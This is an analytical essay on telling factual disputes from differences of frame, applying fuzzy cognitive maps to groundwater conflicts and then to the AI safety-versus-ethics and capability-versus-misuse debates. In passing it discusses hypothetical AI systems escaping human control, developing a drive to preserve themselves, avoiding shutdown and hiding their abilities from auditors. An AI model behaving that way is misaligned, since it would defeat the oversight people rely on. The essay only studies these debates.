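People's answers in interviews also depend on who is asking. The Cypriot government largely failed to register the district's boreholes, mainly because people did not trust its institutions. A farmer with an unlicensed borehole may be just as guarded with an interviewer he takes for an official.

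Q-sorting makes the answers easier to compare. Researchers collect a few dozen statements about an issue and print each on a card. Participants place the cards in a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree", with only a few places at either end, so they have to decide what matters most to them. The researchers then calculate how closely each pair of arrangements matches, and use factor analysis to find groups of people who sorted the cards alike.

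The method can reveal unexpected alliances, such as one between a farmer and an ecologist who both put local control of the water first. But participants sort only statements the researchers have chosen, so the results will miss any frame that the cards leave out. The method also does not show why two people placed the same card differently. One may reject "Closing wells will save the wetland" as false, while another may place it in the middle because the wetland does not interest them.

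A fuzzy cognitive map records what a person thinks causes what. Its variables are joined by arrows, each with a strength between −1 and 1. A positive arrow from A to B means that B rises when A rises, and a negative one means that B falls when A rises. The variables with the most and strongest arrows are the most central. Researchers can raise one variable, such as pumping, and calculate how the others would change according to the map.

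For a simple illustration, suppose that an official and a farmer both think pumping raises the harvest directly, with a strength of 0.5. Both also think good groundwater helps crops, with a strength of 0.8. The official thinks pumping severely damages the groundwater (−0.9), and the farmer thinks it does so only slightly (−0.3). Multiplying along the indirect path and adding the direct effect gives

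- for the official, 0.5 + (−0.9 × 0.8) = −0.22
- for the farmer, 0.5 + (−0.3 × 0.8) = +0.26

They drew the same arrows in the same directions, but one expects more pumping to reduce the harvest and the other expects more pumping to increase it.

Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann describe one way to compare maps like these, which sorts differences into three kinds: a variable appears in only one map, a causal link appears in only one map, or both maps have the same link with different strengths. This helps separate differences of frame from disputes about facts, because a missing variable may mean that one person draws the boundary of the problem more narrowly, while a missing or weaker link is usually a claim about how the world works.

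The division is not exact, because a person may leave something out through ignorance. The Thamesmead researchers add that purely numerical comparisons show little about the themes people pay attention to, and are hard to do on maps with more than a hundred variables. Causal maps also have no natural place for rights. A farmer's belief that the water is his may be the most important part of his frame, even though it causes nothing in the aquifer.

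### What the maps showed in Cyprus and Apulia

In *How to use ambiguity in problem framing for enabling divergent thinking*, Giordano, Pluchinotta and colleagues used fuzzy cognitive maps to measure ambiguity in Kokkinochoria and in Apulia, a region of south-eastern Italy. Farmers in both places depend on groundwater that is becoming saltier. Brugnach had earlier worked with two members of the team on the Apulian case.

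The researchers turned interviews into maps, choosing the variables from keywords. They set the strengths of the arrows themselves. They identified the most central variables, then compared a future in which things go on as they are with one in which farmers overuse the groundwater. They rated each variable's importance by combining its centrality with how strongly overuse would affect it. The table lists the highest-rated variables in Cyprus and what each map implied for farm productivity if overuse continued.

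| Party | Most important variables | Expected effect of overuse on farm productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Water Development Department | Reuse of wastewater, farmers' behaviour, groundwater quality | Not among its main variables |
| Its regional branch | Seawater intrusion, illegal drilling | Slightly negative |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Productivity, water distribution, social sustainability | Negative |
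| Regional agricultural department | Local livelihoods, productivity, salinisation | Negative |
| Farmers' association | Productivity, groundwater quality, energy costs | Negative |
| Farmers | Income | Slightly positive |

Five of the six parties in Cyprus had productivity among their main variables, but only the farmers expected overuse to increase it. Even the farmers' association expected it to fall. Giordano and colleagues conclude that the parties' maps had elements in common, but differed mainly in whether a causal link was positive or negative, and so in how the parties expected things to develop.

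This result is awkward for a study of ambiguity because the direction of a causal link, such as whether overuse reduces harvests, is largely a factual matter. The farmers may have been thinking of next summer and the officials of the next twenty years. If so, they were answering different questions and both could be right. Otherwise, the dispute was about facts. The participants reached a consensus after discussing how they expected the variables to change, but that does not show that their answer was right.

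The changes in Apulia were closer to changes of frame. The regional authority wanted to reduce water use through pricing and direct control. After the parties had seen one another's views, the irrigation consortium, which manages surface water, added illegal pumping to its map and recognised that farmers need information early enough to act on it. The regional authority added the consortium's influence on farmers to its own map.

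Each party had therefore broadened its view of the problem, but some of this may have been ordinary learning. If the consortium had not known how much illegal pumping went on, it filled a gap in its knowledge. But if it had known and had considered pumping someone else's responsibility, it changed its frame. The new variable looks the same on the map in either case, so the researchers would have to ask the consortium which had happened.

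Giordano and colleagues say that making people aware of their differences made discussion much easier and helped produce new proposals, such as shared management of the Apulian aquifers. They had no comparison groups that met without seeing the maps, so the meetings themselves may explain much of the improvement. The method also takes a lot of time and needs the same people to stay until the end. The participants asked for figures on how well the proposed measures would protect the groundwater, which suggests that they still saw part of the problem as a matter of fact.

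### Mixed disputes and convenient labels

Most real disputes contain more than one kind of disagreement, and it may be impossible to say which is the "real" one. Suppose Vera and Tomas differ about both numbers. She still has 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, but he now has 0.01 × 100 = 1. If a study leads both to accept a probability of 0.01, her figure falls to 10 and the dispute ends, because she now agrees with him in putting present harms first. If it leads both to accept 0.10, his figure rises only to 10, which is still below 20, and they go on disagreeing because of their values. Whether the study ends the dispute could therefore depend on its result, and p meets only one of Chalmers's two conditions.

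In such a case, it makes sense to ask the parties in advance what they would do after each possible result. If they would disagree whatever the study found, the council can save its money. If one result would lead them to agree, the study may be worth paying for, but the council should expect to discuss values if the study finds the other result.

People also have reasons to mislabel a dispute. An irrigation company that claims its aquifer refills quickly may respond to contrary measurements by calling them "one perspective among several". This turns a claim that hydrologists could refute into a frame that others are expected to respect. Calling a dispute merely verbal can also be self-serving. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if this diagnosis is correct, the right thing to do is to declare the dispute over. That outcome suits whoever benefits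 from leaving things as they are. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that, in philosophy at least, the charge carries a heavy burden of proof. A public official should demand at least as much proof before dismissing a complaint this way, since the people who made it may have to live with the result.

A difference of frame can also be presented as a dispute about facts. An agency may treat a choice about what a river is for as a technical question so that its own experts will answer it. Opponents of a project can do the same by demanding one more study when no finding would satisfy them. In the Katari River Basin in Bolivia, Agramont, Villafuerte Philippsborn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating ambiguous waters*, found that a forum for the different parties dealt with ambiguity by imposing a single frame. Large differences in power reinforced this and made the conflicts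 over water worse. People can easily mistake a frame imposed by a stronger party for a description of the facts, because nobody present is in a position to offer another frame.

Bad faith is hard to prove, partly because people can sincerely misjudge their own disputes. Rein and Schon observed that parties disagree about the nature of their disagreements, and this applies to honest people too. An official can look at how a party treats evidence over time. If a company cites measurements that favour it but calls unfavourable ones a perspective, it is using that label selectively.

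The official can also ask each side to write down, before a study begins, which result would change its position. A party that calls the dispute factual should be able to name one. If it cannot, it has no good reason to ask everyone else to wait for the study. If a party says no result could matter, it should not later cite the study as proof that it was right. The official can insist on an answer only from parties that need something from her, such as a permit or a grant, so the most powerful ones may decline.

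## Is present harms versus existential risk a difference of frame or of fact?

Vera and Tomas, the invented council members, could disagree about AI in three ways, all of which appear in the real dispute over which AI risks should come first. People in that dispute give different odds for a catastrophe, disagree about how much weight it deserves, and often describe the problem itself differently. Several studies published since 2024 help show how much each difference matters.

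### What each side thinks the problem is

The two sides roughly match two research fields. People in AI safety study how to keep very capable systems under human control, and many of them worry about existential risk. People in AI ethics mostly study present harms.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario "AI 2027", belongs to the existential-risk side. It expects progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Three of its members set out their views alongside those of two opponents in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025). The three think that alignment, training a system to behave as people intend, will be extremely important for the most advanced systems, because they expect every other means of control to fail as AI becomes more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and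 Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how the ethics field sees the problem. Institutions build old inequalities into a system and then apply it to large numbers of people. The harm comes from the institution as much as from the software, so better software alone will not fix it. Some in this field also object to the other side's priorities. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru did so in *Wired*, in an essay called "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has strongly influenced AI safety.)

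| | Present harms | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Systems already in use harm people, often those who were badly off before | A future system could escape human control |
| Causal story | Institutions build old inequalities into a system and spread them | Developers give a system the wrong goal, and it becomes too capable to correct |
| Evidence | Documented cases and audits of systems in use | Theoretical arguments, forecasts, and tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour |
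| Remedy | Regulation, legal responsibility and a say for the people affected | Research on alignment and control before the most capable systems exist |

Many experts do not fit into either camp. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, 12.5 per cent would have chosen each area. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Someone in either camp could worry about all three. The question covered only five years, though, so the answers do not show fears about later decades.

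### People who reject the split

Some researchers think present harms and existential risk are parts of one problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the AI systems of its time could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody built a system that escaped control. If fake videos and automated fraud led people to distrust everything they saw on a screen, many might ignore genuine warnings about a deadly pandemic. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has likewise argued that existential risk can accumulate from smaller harms.

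Tomas meant something close to this when he refused to give a separate probability for catastrophe. If this view is right, a council cannot simply weigh present harms against the expected harm from a catastrophe, because reducing one would also reduce the other.

The claim is partly empirical. Researchers can study whether AI-generated fraud lowers trust in health warnings, and the 2022 paper calls for estimates of how likely each route is. But a route could exist without mattering much. A person who fears uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could accept every link in the pandemic story and still say that fraud adds very little to the total risk. They might also call the scenario a pandemic risk rather than an AI risk, which would be a conceptual disagreement.

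### The case for a dispute about facts

Researchers have made one serious attempt to find the cruxes of the argument over existential risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, summarises what happened.

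The institute found the 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, discussing and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

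Neither group's forecasts changed much. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused even these changes. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier and larger contest, in which specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

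The 22 participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. Another strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects turned out to be a poor crux, although people often argue about them.

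The groups were answering the same question and expected different things to happen, so their disagreement was at least partly about facts. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Much of the disagreement concerned timing. The sceptics put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at 90 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 88. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, not far from the concerned group's 40.

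Still, some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the premise that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Neither starting point is a mistake, and it is hard to tell from evidence about AI which one to use. This looks more like a difference of frame, even though both groups were answering a factual question.

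The experiment is also limited evidence about present harms, because the institute chose the sceptics for thinking a catastrophe unlikely, not for concern about discrimination or surveillance. A low forecast also doesn't settle what to do. If a catastrophe meant the death of all eight billion people alive, a 0.12 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. Many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts worryingly high.

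A much larger set of opinions points the same way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The revised version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each opinion into its premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The analysis then compared optimists with pessimists to look for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

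| Root disagreements | Existential risk | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

About 85 per cent of the roots of disagreement over existential risk are causes, forecasts or present facts. In one pair, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. Critics of existential-risk talk often want to discuss harm to jobs instead, but that dispute is even more about what will happen.

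Values and definitions seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, but this part of the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. One guest cited reductions in loneliness. Another did not deny them but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the same good.

The study's design limits what these percentages can show about the split between the two sides. Koçak and colleagues compared people who were talking about the same risk, so their method could not record disagreement about which risk deserved discussion. A researcher who thinks extinction is a distraction from police surveillance would not appear in the existential-risk column unless she also gave an opinion on extinction. Human reviewers found nothing invented in a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but podcast guests may also leave out values they expect listeners to share.

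For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts, and 111 answered, most of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, and others saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first cluster tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risk, and they knew less about the theory of AI safety. About 63 per cent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like survival.

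If the doubters had just not met the arguments, the remedy would be to explain them. But people who find an argument convincing are also more likely to study it further, which would produce the same pattern. The forecasting experiment supports this second explanation, since its sceptics had learned the arguments and were still unconvinced. Field's sample is also small. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme he belonged to.

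The two clusters also seem less separate than their names imply. About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

### The case for a difference of frame

The argument for ambiguity starts from the different questions that researchers in the two fields ask. A safety researcher may ask how people can make a powerful system do what its controllers want. An ethics researcher may ask who those controllers are and whose interests the system serves. Answering one question does not settle the other. A perfectly controllable system could still help a government persecute a minority, and a welfare office could stop using a biased system without making superintelligence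 any safer.

The word "alignment" hides this difference. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers often treat it as a property that tests can verify, while for ethics researchers it raises the question of whose values count. Banning the word would clear up some confusion, but the two groups would still want to work on different things.

They also draw the boundary of the problem differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises an influential essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. It rejects this and other predictions, including that there are strict limits to how fast AI can progress. It also denies that anyone can class some risks as "speculative" and give them less priority. Better forecasts would not fully settle this second disagreement, because it concerns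 which risks a policymaker should consider at all.

The two fields largely work apart, as one would expect if they have different frames. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, half from two ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. They had a language model score each paper for how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without really engaging with it, 59 tried to connect the two and 32 attacked the other field.

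They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but scores like these cannot detect a refusal. Someone who writes about bias in medical images has no particular reason to mention superintelligence. The figure does show that open hostility is rare in research papers, at under one per cent, though it does not cover what people say to each other elsewhere.

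Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found the papers by searching for keywords and then checking the matches with a language model. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are between authors on the same side. Of the pairs with one author from each side, 16.9 per cent were connected through five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

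However, the 83.1 per cent figure describes only the authors at the two ends of the field. The paper also gives separate rates of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors, and the three percentages are consistent only if all of them exclude collaborations with "mixed" authors, whose papers matched keywords from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed. A single matching keyword could make an author mixed, so this group may connect the two sides less than it appears to, but it is too large to ignore.

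The paper also emphasises how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between them. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so most of this concentration is a feature of academic networks in general rather than of safety and ethics.

We would expect separate literatures from two frames, but also from two specialities. Cardiologists and dermatologists rarely write papers together, yet nobody thinks they disagree. As with the botanist and the tax inspector, people asking different questions come into conflict only when one decision has to serve both.

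### The case for a conflict over money and influence

Many decisions have to address both present harms and existential risk. A foundation has one budget, a newspaper has one front page, and a parliament has limited time for an AI law. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. On this view, each side's framing of the problem is also an argument for giving that side more resources.

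This would explain why the complaint about distraction matters so much. Critics often say that talk of existential risk draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. If resources were unlimited, the complaint would disappear, but the fields would still frame AI differently.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider one version of the complaint, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts from present harms. For this to be right, the hype must have grown, the talk must have caused it, and it must have reduced the effort that goes into present harms. They question the second step because they find it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry about existential risk. They take another version more seriously,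 in which technology executives warn about AI while resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. That could well distract from present harms.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint in an experiment. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, people who read existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. Foundations and regulators may behave differently, because they have to divide up money and working hours. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require tracing grants, staff and legislation over several years.

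Part of the conflict is over what people's actions mean, which Dewulf and Biesbroek call strategic ambiguity. When the head of an AI company warns of extinction, one listener may think the warning is sincere and another may think it is meant to advertise how powerful the product is.

But money alone cannot explain the dispute. Some people on each side would gain nothing from a larger budget for their cause, and those who would gain usually chose that cause because they already thought it important. Explaining the dispute by money also makes it too easy to dismiss people. If a council decides that a critic of surveillance or a forecaster who warns about extinction only wants funding, it can avoid asking whether that person is right.

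### Did rapid progress bring the sides closer?

Measured AI capabilities rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, but there is little sign that these results brought people closer together. In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still described the divide as persistent, and the priorities of 272 experts, published that June, varied widely. One might expect more agreement by then if the dispute were mainly about how capable AI would become.

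This is a weak test, though, because nobody has asked the same people from both sides the same questions before and after the rise. Both sides could also claim to have expected it, and a result that both sides expected cannot show which of them is right. In their 2025 text, Kapoor and colleagues all thought that AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think such benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do a real job, so a high score would not worry them much. Members of the AI Futures Project agree there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but think it is smaller.

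People who work on present harms have even less reason to change their minds, because a more capable system can discriminate against people or spy on them more effectively. Both sides may see new capabilities as confirming what they were already saying.

Shared evidence may also not narrow the gap for a mathematical reason. Suppose the two groups in the forecasting experiment start from their final forecasts of 20 and 0.12 per cent. Like the two hydrologists who disagreed about the water table, they then see independent findings that each multiply their odds by ten.

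| Findings so far | Concerned group | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

The gap between the groups more than quadruples before it closes. Someone who checked after two findings might conclude that the groups had polarised and no longer cared about evidence, although both had reasoned perfectly. Real findings are seldom this strong, and people disagree about how strong they are, so the gap could stay wide for years.

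Evidence can affect at least some of the forecasts in the dispute. When the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025, three of its authors gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. By November they had moved these later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033, because of events and improvements to their model.

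### The parts of the dispute

It makes more sense to classify the separate questions than to choose one label for everything.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI, and how soon? | Empirical | Evidence about what systems can do and whether people can control them, though perhaps not soon |
| Does talk of extinction make the public care less about present harms? | Empirical | Experiments, which so far suggest that it does not |
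| Does it take money and officials' time away from present harms? | Empirical | Records of grants, staff and legislation |
| Do present harms make a catastrophe more likely? | Empirical | Studies of each proposed route |
| What do "safety" and "alignment" cover? | Conceptual | Saying what one means without using the word |
| How much do future generations count compared with people whom AI harms today? | Value | Bargaining or a vote |
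| How much evidence is enough to act on? | Partly value | Agreement on who should bear the cost of a mistake |
| Is the problem a system that nobody controls, or the people and institutions that control it? | Ambiguity | Talks that connect the two descriptions |
| Who gets the next grant? | Conflict of interest | Negotiation, or a larger budget |

The empirical questions are important enough that nobody should describe the whole dispute as a matter of perspective. An AI company that called existential risk "just one framing" would be using the same trick the irrigation company used to dismiss unwelcome measurements, and so would a safety researcher who called measured discrimination "a different frame".

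Yet answering the empirical questions would probably not end the dispute. If everyone accepted the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, some safety researchers would change jobs, but others would say that a one in 830 chance of losing everything was still too high. If everyone accepted 20 per cent, most people who now put present harms first would probably want much more work on preventing catastrophe. Many would still ask who should control the safer systems, because that question does not depend on the probability.

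The most useful label therefore depends on the decision. An agency that wants to know whether a model can copy itself to another computer should pay for tests, because its question is empirical. But a foundation dividing its budget between the two fields faces nearly every question in the table. It would do well to decide what the money is for before commissioning forecasts, because otherwise some of its advisers will regard the forecasts as irrelevant.

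### What dialogue has achieved

In November 2025, Kapoor and colleagues published the best-documented agreement between opponents. It began at a two-day workshop in July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then brought together three of the people who wrote "AI 2027" and the two who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". He drafted the text from their conversations, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

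The result was a list of 11 points. The five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with more technical expertise, and they thought a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

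Much of their dispute is factual. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI were developed and put to use within ten years, the world would not be normal at all and their account would have failed. The two sides therefore agree about what would follow from this but disagree about whether it will happen. They also differ conceptually, because Narayanan and Kapoor see strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they do not think anybody could simply build it in a laboratory.

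In the agreement, each side kept its own frame and looked for measures that fitted both. Of the five strategies for dealing with ambiguity, the joint text is therefore closer to negotiation than to dialogical learning. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

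The agreement is also more between people with two different views of AI's future than between the two sides of this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor used to write mainly about AI's present and near-term effects, but neither discrimination nor surveillance appears in any of the 11 points. A similar exercise might be harder with people who work on those harms, since they would be less interested in when strong AGI will arrive.

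In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two sides could use an "incompletely theorised agreement", a principle from constitutional law in which people support the same decision for different reasons, without having to persuade each other first. For example, both sides might want a law that gives independent auditors access to AI models. One side would hope that the auditors would catch a biased hiring system, and the other that they would catch a model that hides its abilities.

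This is a sensible way to get a law passed, but the disagreement may return when someone has to carry it out. If auditors have 500 hours for each model, they must decide how to divide them between bias and hidden abilities, which the law's supporters never settled. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about a related problem, in which two groups share a conference or policy forum and appear united but never discuss where their concerns conflict. They would prefer the fields to work together on specific problems both already study, such as making AI systems more transparent, without asking either to give up its worldview.

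Roytburg and Miller propose a shared test that requires a model both to resist attempts to make it misbehave and to treat different groups of people fairly. Such a test would stop developers from satisfying one field while ignoring the other. Somebody would still have to set a pass mark for each half and decide what happens to a model that passes only one.

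## Is capability versus misuse a difference of frame or of fact?

A pass mark for AI models makes sense only if a model can be dangerous or safe in itself, and not everyone accepts that. Two officials may both fear that terrorists will make a virus, yet disagree about whether to look for the danger in the AI model or in the people and laboratories around it.

The two views partly correspond to two professions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the place where people will use it, which it calls "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of the most advanced AI models usually practice what the paper calls "upstream" safety. They look at things that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model can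 evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

### The dangerous model and the dangerous use

In the capability framing, a model that can do great damage is dangerous no matter who holds it. Assessing that danger requires testing the most the model can do, so testers often switch off its safeguards first. The matching rule sets a threshold of ability at which the developer must add protections or withhold the model.

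OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern. It tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's capacity to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the "High" capability threshold could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one at the "Critical" threshold could introduce unprecedented new ones. The definition of "High" includes a comparison with the world as it is, which is more typical of the misuse framing.

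Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known statement of the misuse framing in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a fraudulent website. A model that helps write the email is given only a message with an urgent deadline and a link, not the website itself, so it cannot refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails altogether.

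They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where criminals use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also suggested that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. An analyst who can review hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request.

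The essay's position is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also wanted testers to look for new offensive abilities and give defenders early warning, which requires measuring what models can do.

### What does a model add?

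Someone who holds the misuse framing will want to know how much worse a model makes things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about open models, whose weights (internal values) anybody can download. An assessment of marginal risk has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

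Kapoor and colleagues judged that the risk added by open models depended on the threat. They thought the models added little risk of attackers finding security flaws in software, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. But they thought the models added considerable risk of people making fake sexual images of real people, because making them no longer took technical skill and nobody could recall the models once they were public.

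The 2024 cybersecurity finding is now dated. Kapoor and colleagues said it assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra is not an open model, so this result does not refute the 2024 finding, but it does show that an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date as soon as capabilities change.

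The estimate also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. If each new model raises successful attacks by 10 per cent over the one before, a regulator who compares every model with its predecessor will see ten small increases and may approve all ten. A regulator who compares the tenth model with a world without any of them will find 2.6 times as many attacks. Both calculations are correct. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, and no measurement shows which one a regulator should use. They also say that their method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits and cannot cover unforeseen risks.

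### Moving a risk from one framing to the other

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, agreed with much of the essay but objected to the blanket claim. Some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the system or setting around it, and working out where each belongs takes care. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves divided the subject more finely in 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the AI Futures Project criticised, discusses accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment separately.

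Engineers can test where a safeguard works best, but the results may not settle whether to treat a risk as a matter of capability or misuse. OpenAI's handling of persuasion is an example. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The models were as persuasive as before, but the company would now focus mostly on who was using them to persuade people, and for what purpose.

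In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many of the problems need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking models' ability to persuade. The first version of the framework had set a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A company could measure how close its model is to that threshold, but the result would not settle whether it should treat persuasion as a property of its product or as something its customers do.

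### A biology trial that both sides can cite

The best experimental evidence for the misuse framing is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

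The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

A reader who thinks in terms of misuse may find this reassuring, since the internet group is the baseline needed to estimate marginal risk, and the trial detected no added benefit from the models. But someone more concerned with capability may reply that the trial measured how much beginners got out of the models rather than what the models can do.

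Much of their disagreement is factual. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of people who finished from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

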